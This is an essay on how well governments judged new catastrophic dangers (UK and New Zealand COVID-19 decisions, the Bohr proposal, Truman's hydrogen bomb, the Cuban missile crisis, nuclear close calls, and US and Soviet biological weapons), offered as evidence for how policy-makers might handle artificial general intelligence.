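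China's record also depends on the end date chosen. Its government had enough control over daily life to suppress the virus for almost three years. In December 2022 it abruptly lifted most restrictions, at the start of winter and before many old people were fully vaccinated. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 1.9 million more people than normal died in the next two months. Few states had the capacity to suppress the virus for so long, but lifting the restrictions at that time was a failure of judgement, because the government had had two years to vaccinate old people and prepare hospitals.

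### What British ministers knew

The best evidence on leaders' judgement comes from inquiries with access to documents and witnesses, because death rates can't show what leaders believed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) examined the years before the pandemic. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (quoted in Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, concentrated on influenza, and dealt much more with coping with the deaths than with stopping the spread. Yet many people in Britain and abroad had thought the country was among the best prepared in the world, as its second place in the index suggests.

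The inquiry blamed both ministers and their advisers for this. It found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough, while advisers had fallen into groupthink, in which members of a group stop questioning what they all believe. Hallett recommended "red teams", outsiders whose job is to attack the official plan. This is similar to the devil's advocacy that worked in experiments on business students.

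Hallett's second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* (November 2025), covers the decisions themselves. In her summary, she calls February 2020 "a lost month". By then scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing much more serious illness there than the authorities had reported. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that in the "reasonable worst case" up to 80% of the population would catch it. If one infection in 100 were fatal, that would mean more than 500,000 deaths in a country of 67 million.

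The warning had therefore reached the government's leaders, unlike the reports that Chinese officials suppressed during the Great Leap Forward. But ministers seem to have misjudged the country's defences at least as badly as they misjudged the virus. The BBC's Leila Nathoo reports that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, repeatedly told the Cabinet that the country was well prepared, and that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was too optimistic that the virus would come to nothing. Johnson did not chair the government's emergency committee on the virus until 2 March, after it had met five times without him.

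The form of the warning may have made it easier to discount. A reasonable worst case describes what could happen without giving its probability, much like the advice Ford received in 1976. A minister can accept that such a scenario is possible and still act as if it will never happen. Even a 10% chance of 500,000 deaths means 50,000 expected deaths, which would have justified planning in February for a lockdown. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that ministers did not consider a mandatory lockdown until it was too late to avoid one.

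The UK government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. Hallett says that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to July by 48%, or about 23,000. This figure comes from modelling, and nobody can check it against what would really have happened. It is lower than the reduction of about 75% that simple arithmetic gives if infections double every three and a half days, and so quadruple in a week. The advice of 16 March and people's own caution had probably slowed the spread before the lockdown began.

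Hallett accepts that ministers faced "unenviable choices" with poor data, which makes the first wave weaker evidence against them. She is much harsher about the autumn, when they had better data, more tests and plenty of warning. Scientific advisers put forward a short lockdown in September 2020, but the UK government waited until 5 November to impose one in England. In December all four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while a more transmissible variant spread. The governments can't blame these mistakes on the danger being new.

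The four governments also allow a small comparison, since they had similar information but very different amounts of power. In February the smaller three did no better than the UK government, on whose money and scientific advice they partly depended. Their responses diverged in the autumn. Scotland imposed strict local measures quickly and avoided another national lockdown that season. Wales acted too late and had the highest age-adjusted mortality of the four between August and December. In Northern Ireland, where disputes between parties disrupted decisions, restrictions lapsed for a week and cases rose by 25%.

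Ministers made far better decisions about vaccines. In 2020 the British and American governments ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. If each vaccine has an independent 30% chance of working, a government that buys only one will probably end up with nothing, while a government that buys six has an 88% chance of getting at least one that works (1 − 0.7⁶). Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, which Hallett calls "a remarkable achievement". A poorer government could have understood the same argument but been unable to pay for six vaccines.

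The current government has not had to defend its own record, because Starmer's party was in opposition in 2020. In a written statement to Parliament, *Thursday 20th November 2025*, Starmer (2025) acknowledged the suffering and set out Hallett's conclusion that ministers had repeated their mistakes. The UK Government later responded formally to the report. It had also run a large national pandemic exercise in the autumn of 2025, after Hallett's first report called for regular ones. If the Danish experiment on politicians who had to justify their answers is a good guide, the ministers who took the decisions would find Hallett's criticism harder to accept.

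### A smaller country that changed its plan

New Zealand is about as rich as Britain per person but much less powerful, and it came only 35th in the 2019 index. Its pandemic plan was also for influenza. On 14 March 2020, when the country had six confirmed cases, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that almost everyone arriving would have to isolate for two weeks. On 23 March, when it had 102 cases and no deaths, she announced a national lockdown to begin two days later. Britain announced its own lockdown the same day, when it had more than 6,000 cases and 335 deaths. Britain has about 13 times as many people, but its confirmed cases per person were roughly five times as high.

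New Zealand's government soon committed to eliminating the virus, a goal its influenza plan had not included. The country recorded 25 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Ledesma and colleagues place it among the countries with the lowest mortality ratios in the world, and credit strong leadership, close coordination between institutions and clear communication.

Luck also helped New Zealand, which is remote and confirmed its first case four weeks after Britain did. Ardern mentioned Italy's outbreak when she announced the lockdown, but British ministers could see it too. By the middle of March, both governments had good reason to doubt plans designed for influenza. Ardern's government dropped its plan while cases were still few enough for elimination to be possible. Her choice fitted the evidence available at the time, so it would have been reasonable even if the virus had later got through.

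### Wealth and familiar disasters

Wealth seems to protect countries much more clearly against dangers they have often faced than against new ones. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) examined deaths from earthquakes, floods, storms, landslides and extreme temperatures in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. In 1990 a typical country with an income below $2,000 per person lost about 9.4 people per million a year to such disasters, compared with 1.8 in a country with an income above $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people.

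Governments learn from past disasters what to spend money on. After an earthquake, a rich country knows which kinds of buildings collapse and can afford to strengthen or replace them before the next one. Britain could have afforded a large Covid testing system in February 2020, since the government later budgeted £37 billion over two years for one, but ministers had not yet understood that they would need it.

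## How well did leaders judge the danger of nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are a better test of leaders' judgement than COVID-19 was, because they were completely new in 1945 and a nuclear war could kill the people who decide to risk one. But choosing which decisions to examine is hard, because eighty years of history contain examples of both prudent and reckless leaders.

### Choosing the cases

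In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled events resembling the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Sinick had argued that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that make a past case informative. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, and the world has very little experience of it. Dealing with it requires careful preparation and difficult international cooperation. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to succeed, and the outcome matters to the whole world.

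These features describe many novel catastrophic risks besides AI. The personal reasons are especially useful for studying judgement, because leaders who have them are less likely to neglect a risk out of indifference. MIRI set climate change aside partly because its harms fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so a leader who neglects it may be indifferent rather than mistaken. Nuclear weapons fit the list much better. Selecting cases by these features also avoids selecting them by outcome.

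MIRI said that it had looked at only a few cases and couldn't draw confident conclusions. Sinick's reading of the 2008 financial crisis relied on one book, and he called his work on the Cuban missile crisis very shallow. He thought policy-makers had made many poor decisions before and during the missile crisis. He argued that their conduct was evidence against trusting elites with AI, even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only 1%. MIRI described this as a guess that people shouldn't take too seriously until somebody had studied the history properly.

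For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were succeeding. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 possible examples and scored them out of 10. None was clearly as far-sighted as the actions of the physicist Leó Szilárd, which scored 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest, with 7.11. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons scored 6.14. The hotline between Moscow and Washington scored only 3.90, because the two governments set it up in response to a problem they had already met.

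The researcher called the ratings highly subjective, and for more than half the cases the upper estimate exceeded Szilárd's score, so the survey is poor evidence that foresight is rare. Successful foresight is also hard to find in half an hour, because prevented disasters leave little trace.

Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that makes such a reaction possible. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish their results. He also helped write *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), a warning about nuclear bombs sent to the White House that August.

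His foresight about physics did not extend to German policy. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" of what Hitler might be doing led Roosevelt to build the bomb. Germany had a nuclear research programme, but it never came close to a weapon. Roosevelt's fear was mistaken but reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and he could not know how far their work had progressed.

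Szilárd had no power to decide anything. In July 1945 he circulated a petition about the use of the bomb, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, looked for ways to act against him. Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann for help (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. He had employed Szilárd at Oxford and had known about his chain-reaction ideas before fission was discovered. He had also been involved in the previous year's dispute over Niels Bohr.

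### Bohr's warning in 1944

Bohr, an eminent Danish physicist, escaped to Britain in the autumn of 1943 and learned there how far the bomb project had advanced. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes extracts from his July 1944 memorandum, in which he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the weapon unless countries agreed in time on how to control it. In March 1945 he added that the bomb would probably soon become simpler to make, so that any large industrial nation could acquire it.

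Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, described Bohr's proposal in lectures printed by The New York Review of Books. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to collapse after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk privately to Stalin before the weapon existed about how to control it. An offer made after the Americans had the bomb could look like a threat.

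The idea had influential supporters. John Anderson, the British minister in charge of the project, favoured it, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took it to Roosevelt. But Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Cherwell had done nothing to prepare Churchill, and the two bickered while Bohr, a poor speaker, had little chance to speak. Churchill asked whether Bohr was talking about "politics or physics" (DeGroot 2013, *Politics or physics?*). Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr in August, and Bohr left encouraged.

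On 18 or 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) Bohr had suggested a confidential approach to one government, not an announcement to the world, with a public explanation only after the two sides had agreed.

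Roosevelt kept no minutes of the conversations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, so nobody can reconstruct how the misunderstanding arose. But it had spread to Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime science and should have known better. Bush met Roosevelt and Cherwell a few days later. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) summarised Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and joint British and American control after the war. Such control would have excluded the Soviet Union, which Bohr wanted to include.

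Bush himself feared that close collaboration with Britain, without regard to the rest of the world, would damage relations with Russia. He didn't tell Roosevelt this because Cherwell was in the room. The next day, he wrote to the chemist James Conant, his colleague on the project, that world peace required "some of the best possible minds" and that he greatly feared the president was proceeding without them (*Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944). The Blu-ray executives Wei Dai describes missed their experts' doubts in much the same way.

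The suspicion of Bohr was also mistaken. Bush and Groves saw little danger that he would reveal the project's secrets. Stalin's security chief arranged for a Soviet physicist to visit him in December 1945, but Bohr gave away only "some atomic generalities", according to Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr*. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the authorities had cleared to work at Oppenheimer's laboratory, was passing detailed designs to Moscow, so Stalin already knew about the secret that Churchill and Roosevelt were trying to keep from him.

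Churchill and Roosevelt couldn't have known about Fuchs, and they had good reasons to doubt that Stalin would open Soviet factories to foreign inspectors. Stalin rejected the American plan for international control in 1946, but that was after Hiroshima, and Bohr had predicted that an offer made that late would look like coercion. Refusing to approach Stalin may have been the right decision. But Churchill and Roosevelt rejected a proposal Bohr hadn't made and never weighed his actual one.

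Other people gave American leaders similar warnings. In April 1945, Stimson told the new president, Harry Truman, that it was "practically certain" the United States could not remain the only country with the bomb (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson, 1945). In June, Stimson's advisory committee agreed that the Americans should raise the weapon's future with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. At Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer thought this was "carrying casualness rather far".

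### Truman's seven-minute meeting

After the Soviet test of August 1949, Truman had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers knew a good deal about the danger. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, explained that only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power. The Atomic Energy Commission warned Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. The commissioners thought that the Russians could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans could, and that the United States could detect the first Russian test of one.

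All eight members of the advisory committee who attended opposed an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally and set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and argued that instruments could probably detect a violation without inspectors. The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against going ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Senator Brien McMahon were on the other side. The Joint Chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief.

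Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, listened to Oppenheimer and Conant but couldn't see why American restraint would make Stalin hold back. Later evidence supports him. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet project in 1948, later wrote that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Truman received the final recommendation on the hydrogen bomb in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. According to Bundy, he did not read the supporting analysis. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that the United States had no choice. This is the kind of reasoning we would expect if the race argument is correct.

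Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly on the evidence he had, but that his options were too narrow. Truman could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory. The ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue. It had to come before the first test, because afterwards at least one side would know how to make the weapon. Bundy says nobody presented this option to Truman.

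The Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum of November 1949 told Truman in one sentence that two of the scientists favoured a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, conditional on a Soviet one. It also reported that Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, the two commissioners most willing to build the bomb, wanted to approach Moscow through secret diplomatic channels first. Among its technical points, it noted that a Soviet test would be detectable. Truman therefore had all the parts of a proposal for a mutual pledge backed by test detection, but no one combined them, and he asked no question that would have led anyone to do so.

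Secrecy was partly to blame, since it kept the number of participants small and prevented them from testing their ideas in public. George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser, did not know how many atomic bombs his own country had. Truman also wanted to act before a public debate could force him into a decision. Truman (1950) formally asked the Atomic Energy Commission only to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. But Secretary of State Acheson had removed from the recommendation a paragraph that would have deferred the decision on development, and a secret order in March called for an all-out effort.

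Truman's error was that he never considered delaying the hydrogen bomb to try diplomacy with Stalin first. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have started after the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, in its introduction to York, calls the committee's opposition to the bomb basically correct. York knew in hindsight how far the Soviets had progressed, and Bundy replies that no president could have survived politically if the Soviet Union had seemed to be winning. But Bundy's objection applies to renouncing the bomb, and much less to a few months of diplomacy while theoretical work continued. Stalin would probably have refused, but even a small chance of avoiding the weapon would have been worth the delay.

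### What Washington did not know in October 1962

Kennedy spent far longer on the Cuban missile crisis than Truman had on the hydrogen bomb. He secretly recorded many of the meetings, so historians can check what his advisers told him. In September 1962, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because it had never taken such a risk outside its own territory. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, disagreed. On 16 October, aides showed Kennedy photographs of the missile sites.

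Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and so did he. The Joint Chiefs wanted a large one, followed by an invasion. When Kennedy leaned towards a naval blockade instead, General Curtis LeMay told him it was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Kennedy chose the blockade because it gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to withdraw and still allowed an attack later.

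He did so without knowing how dangerous an attack would have been. American intelligence estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but there were more than 40,000. The Soviet forces had roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads, as well as the warheads for the missiles that could reach American cities. Some of the short-range warheads were for cruise missiles aimed at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Moscow had forbidden local commanders to use the warheads without permission, but no physical lock stopped them from doing so. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned only in 1992 that these warheads had been in Cuba. On 27 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs had recommended bombing the island within two days and invading a week later.

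The Americans knew even less about the danger at sea. Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the charges, but Soviet officers later said it never reached the submarines. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard B-59, recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, helped calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have disputed his account.

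On the same day, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without authority from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but he held back. Another American aircraft strayed over Siberia. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

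Kennedy chose well given the evidence he had. He didn't know about the short-range warheads, but he seems to have understood that his information might be wrong, and he preferred a course that allowed for mistakes. His earlier record is weaker. The failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and a covert campaign against its government gave Khrushchev a reason to send the missiles. Khrushchev made the larger error when he assumed that he could install dozens of missiles 90 miles from Florida before anyone noticed. But he corrected it within days, even though doing so badly damaged his reputation.

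It is unclear how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to war during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the odds between one in three and even. Bundy, who attended the same meetings, later put them as low as 1 in 100. The outcome doesn't show which estimate was more accurate. But if a war would have killed 200 million people, even Bundy's figure means two million expected deaths, which supports Sinick's argument that the risk was far too high.

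The secrecy of the promise about Turkey also misled later leaders. The few men who knew about the bargain, including Bundy, concealed it, so for years most officials and the public believed that Khrushchev had simply backed down because Kennedy stood firm. A president who relied on that version would have thought standing firm was safer than Kennedy had found it.

### Reagan and Soviet fear

Ronald Reagan already feared nuclear war when he became president in 1981. He said in a radio address in April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But he assumed Soviet leaders knew that the United States would never attack them, and his administration expanded its forces and denounced the Soviet Union with little concern that Moscow might take the threat literally. He later came to believe that Soviet leaders really were afraid of the United States.

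Several events in late 1983 shook that assumption. In September Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. In October Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Senior officials then briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in its annual Able Archer exercise, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain, reported that Moscow feared a surprise attack.

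On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them no one intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech that stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America.

Reagan's own intelligence agencies told him in May 1984 that they believed strongly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that the agencies had been too confident, and that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Historians still disagree about how serious the danger was. Simon Miles, who worked in Eastern European archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet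 commanders knew that Able Archer, which NATO held in November 1983, was an exercise, and that they never came close to attacking.

Reagan's new view was sensible whichever account is right, because reassuring Moscow carried little risk and misjudging its fears could have been disastrous. It is less clear whether he reached that view by weighing evidence. The political scientist Beth Fischer credits the shocks of that autumn with changing his policy, but his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been pressing for talks since early 1983, and an election was approaching. Vividness is also an unreliable guide to risk, as shown by the Dutch politicians who overestimated the risk of a terrorist attack on King's Day. In this case, though, a vivid film led Reagan to take more seriously a danger that his analysts underrated.

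Reagan's insight did not make him a good judge of technology. In March 1983 he announced a programme to build a shield against missiles, after consulting few of the people who would have to design it. Many physicists doubted that it could work, and Soviet leaders feared that it would let the United States strike first and then block their retaliation. At a summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan refused to confine the programme to the laboratory. The following year they agreed to scrap about 2,700 shorter-range missiles.

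### What does survival prove?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. It is tempting to conclude that the danger was small or that leaders managed it well, but the arithmetic gives much less support to this than people expect. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without one is then

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44

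or 44%. If there were no risk at all, the chance would be 100%. Survival is therefore only 1 / 0.44 ≈ 2.3 times as likely if there was no risk as it is if the risk was 1% a year. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now give "no risk" a probability of 69%, and still give 31% to a risk that makes war in the next 81 years more likely than not.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk. The last column assumes that the observer at first considered the row's level of risk and no risk equally likely.

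| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | How far survival shifts the odds towards "no risk" | Probability of "no risk" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1% | 44% | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 2% | 19% | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 64 to 1 | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but only weak evidence against a risk of 0.5%. The danger also varied from year to year. If it had all come from two crises, each with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in both would have been 44% (2/3 × 2/3).

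The evidence is weaker still because a bad enough nuclear war would have left nobody to study the record. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, about 443 would have none in 81 years and 557 would have at least one. If war left no historians in half of those 557, historians would exist in about 721 worlds, and 61% of those worlds would have had no nuclear war. A peaceful record would then shift the odds towards "no risk" by only 1.6 to 1. If every nuclear war left no historians, all surviving historians would see a peaceful record whatever the risk had been, so they could learn nothing about the risk from it. Philosophers dispute this correction, since one can also argue that our existence is itself evidence that the world was fairly safe. A nuclear war in the 1950s would probably have left some historians alive in any case.

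### Restraint or luck?

Even if the risk of nuclear war was low, that would not show whether leaders deserved the credit. Weiner (2023) describes two interpretations of the close calls of the nuclear age. In the first, people stayed calm, technical safeguards worked and leaders deliberately chose not to launch, so accidents are rare exceptions that societies must tolerate for the sake of security. In the second, the world avoided nuclear war by coincidence.

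Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, is the leading advocate of the second reading. He told the podcast Vis-à-Vis (2022) that people wrongly take the absence of unwanted explosions as proof of perfect control, when in key instances things beyond anyone's control prevented them. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, adds that scholars share the problem, because their work has been biased towards cases that the world survived.

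There is good evidence that leaders showed restraint when they deliberately considered using nuclear weapons. Truman did not use them in Korea, even when Chinese troops drove his army back and the Soviet Union had very few bombs to retaliate with. Eisenhower declined to use them in Indochina in 1954. The United States later lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using them. Luck is a poor explanation for so many refusals by such different leaders, although fear of retaliation explains some of them.

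The evidence for luck comes mainly from accidents and misunderstandings. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer who reviewed the accident later wrote that one simple switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

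Petrov and Arkhipov arguably showed good judgement, but their leaders can't take credit for it. Soviet leaders hadn't planned for Petrov to be on duty that night, and the other three submarines off Cuba did not have Arkhipov aboard. During Able Archer, an American air force intelligence officer, Leonard Perroots, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one in response. The 1990 review called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he did not know how frightened Moscow might be. For a president or general secretary, such escapes were luck, so they are no evidence that the leader had judged the danger well.

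A long list of close calls can support the view that leaders judged the danger well or the view that they judged it badly. Suppose there were 20 close calls. If each had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving them all was only 12% (0.9²⁰), so most were probably less dangerous than that, and the safeguards deserve some of the credit. But if each had a 1% chance, there was still an 18% chance that at least one would lead to war. Few presidents would knowingly have accepted that risk, and most did not know about the incidents behind it. Kennedy, for example, never learned about the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59.

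## How well did governments judge other new technological dangers?

It is hard to tell how well leaders judged nuclear risks because the catastrophe they feared never happened. We know much more about how dangerous some other technologies were. A fair selection of cases has to include dangers that governments recognised in time, dangers they missed or made worse, and false alarms, even though few cases meet all of MIRI's criteria for a useful comparison with AI. For each case, we can ask what warning leaders had, how strong the evidence was, what they decided, what followed, and how much the decision depended on their own judgement.

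### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, and by the late 1960s secret field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. Presidents had paid them little attention. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) recalled that the subject had been "taboo" during his eight years on President Eisenhower's National Security Council. Public concern grew in 1968, when an army nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep.

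Nixon ordered a review soon after he took office. Diplomats, defence officials, intelligence agencies and scientific advisers worked on it for more than six months. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. He also backed a British proposal for a treaty banning the weapons, which only Canada had supported until then.

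He gave his reasons in *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). He argued that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, dismisses global plagues as a red herring because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. The reviewer finds it more plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon that hostile countries could use to offset the American nuclear arsenal. Bill Joy's account of the decision is similar.

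The objection is right about the American arsenal, but Nixon was talking about biological weapons in general. The Soviet Union had already made weapons from smallpox and plague, which can spread from person to person. Whichever reason mattered most to Nixon, it supported his decision to renounce biological weapons. The United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons, so it lost little by abandoning a weapon that poorer enemies might copy.

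Nixon's contribution was to ask for the review and accept an answer that ended an established military programme. He didn't rely on other countries following his example, and said intelligence agencies would keep watching their programmes. Kissinger's order putting the decision into effect, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also required officials to review American biological research every year. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that neither man mentions the decision in his memoirs, so it seems neither thought of it as one of his great achievements.

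### Why the Soviet Union did the opposite

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, its leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme broke international law from March 1975, when the treaty came into force. The negotiators had dropped a British provision for on-site inspection, so other countries had no easy way to find out.

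Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the programme's expansion partly to scientists who wanted money for biology. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up on genetic engineering. According to former colleagues, he said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the new programme.

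His argument suited the generals. They believed that the United States was ahead militarily overall, and they were used to copying American technology. Soviet military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American threats. Zilinskas thinks that probably no one in the General Staff opposed acquiring the new weapons. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was seeking better relations with the West, and a large secret arms programme may have helped him reassure colleagues who opposed this.

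The Soviet leaders seem to have believed that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The FBI and the army had encouraged this belief by sending Moscow false reports of a hidden programme through a double agent, and they continued after Nixon's announcement. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the reports stopped by the middle of that year. Researchers disagree about how much the deception mattered. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says that it may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. After interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

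The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. Some factories stood ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. But Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles, and the sprays and bombs that the military developed could reach only Alaska within the United States. The likely targets were in Europe and China.

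The programme killed Soviet citizens. In April 1979 workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace missing air filters, and anthrax spores drifted over the city. At least 80 people fell ill and at least 68 died, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence agencies suspected the plant, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom they consulted, had doubts. According to the National Security Archive, he pointed out that the reports gave no evidence of intestinal anthrax and relied mostly on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that investigated in Sverdlovsk. Its paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. The agencies had been right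 about the plant, and Meselson had been too sceptical.

Later leaders could not or would not stop the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, who raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg notes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, and that he was losing control of the country. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. But he left the same officials in charge, and they obstructed inspections that Russia had agreed to.

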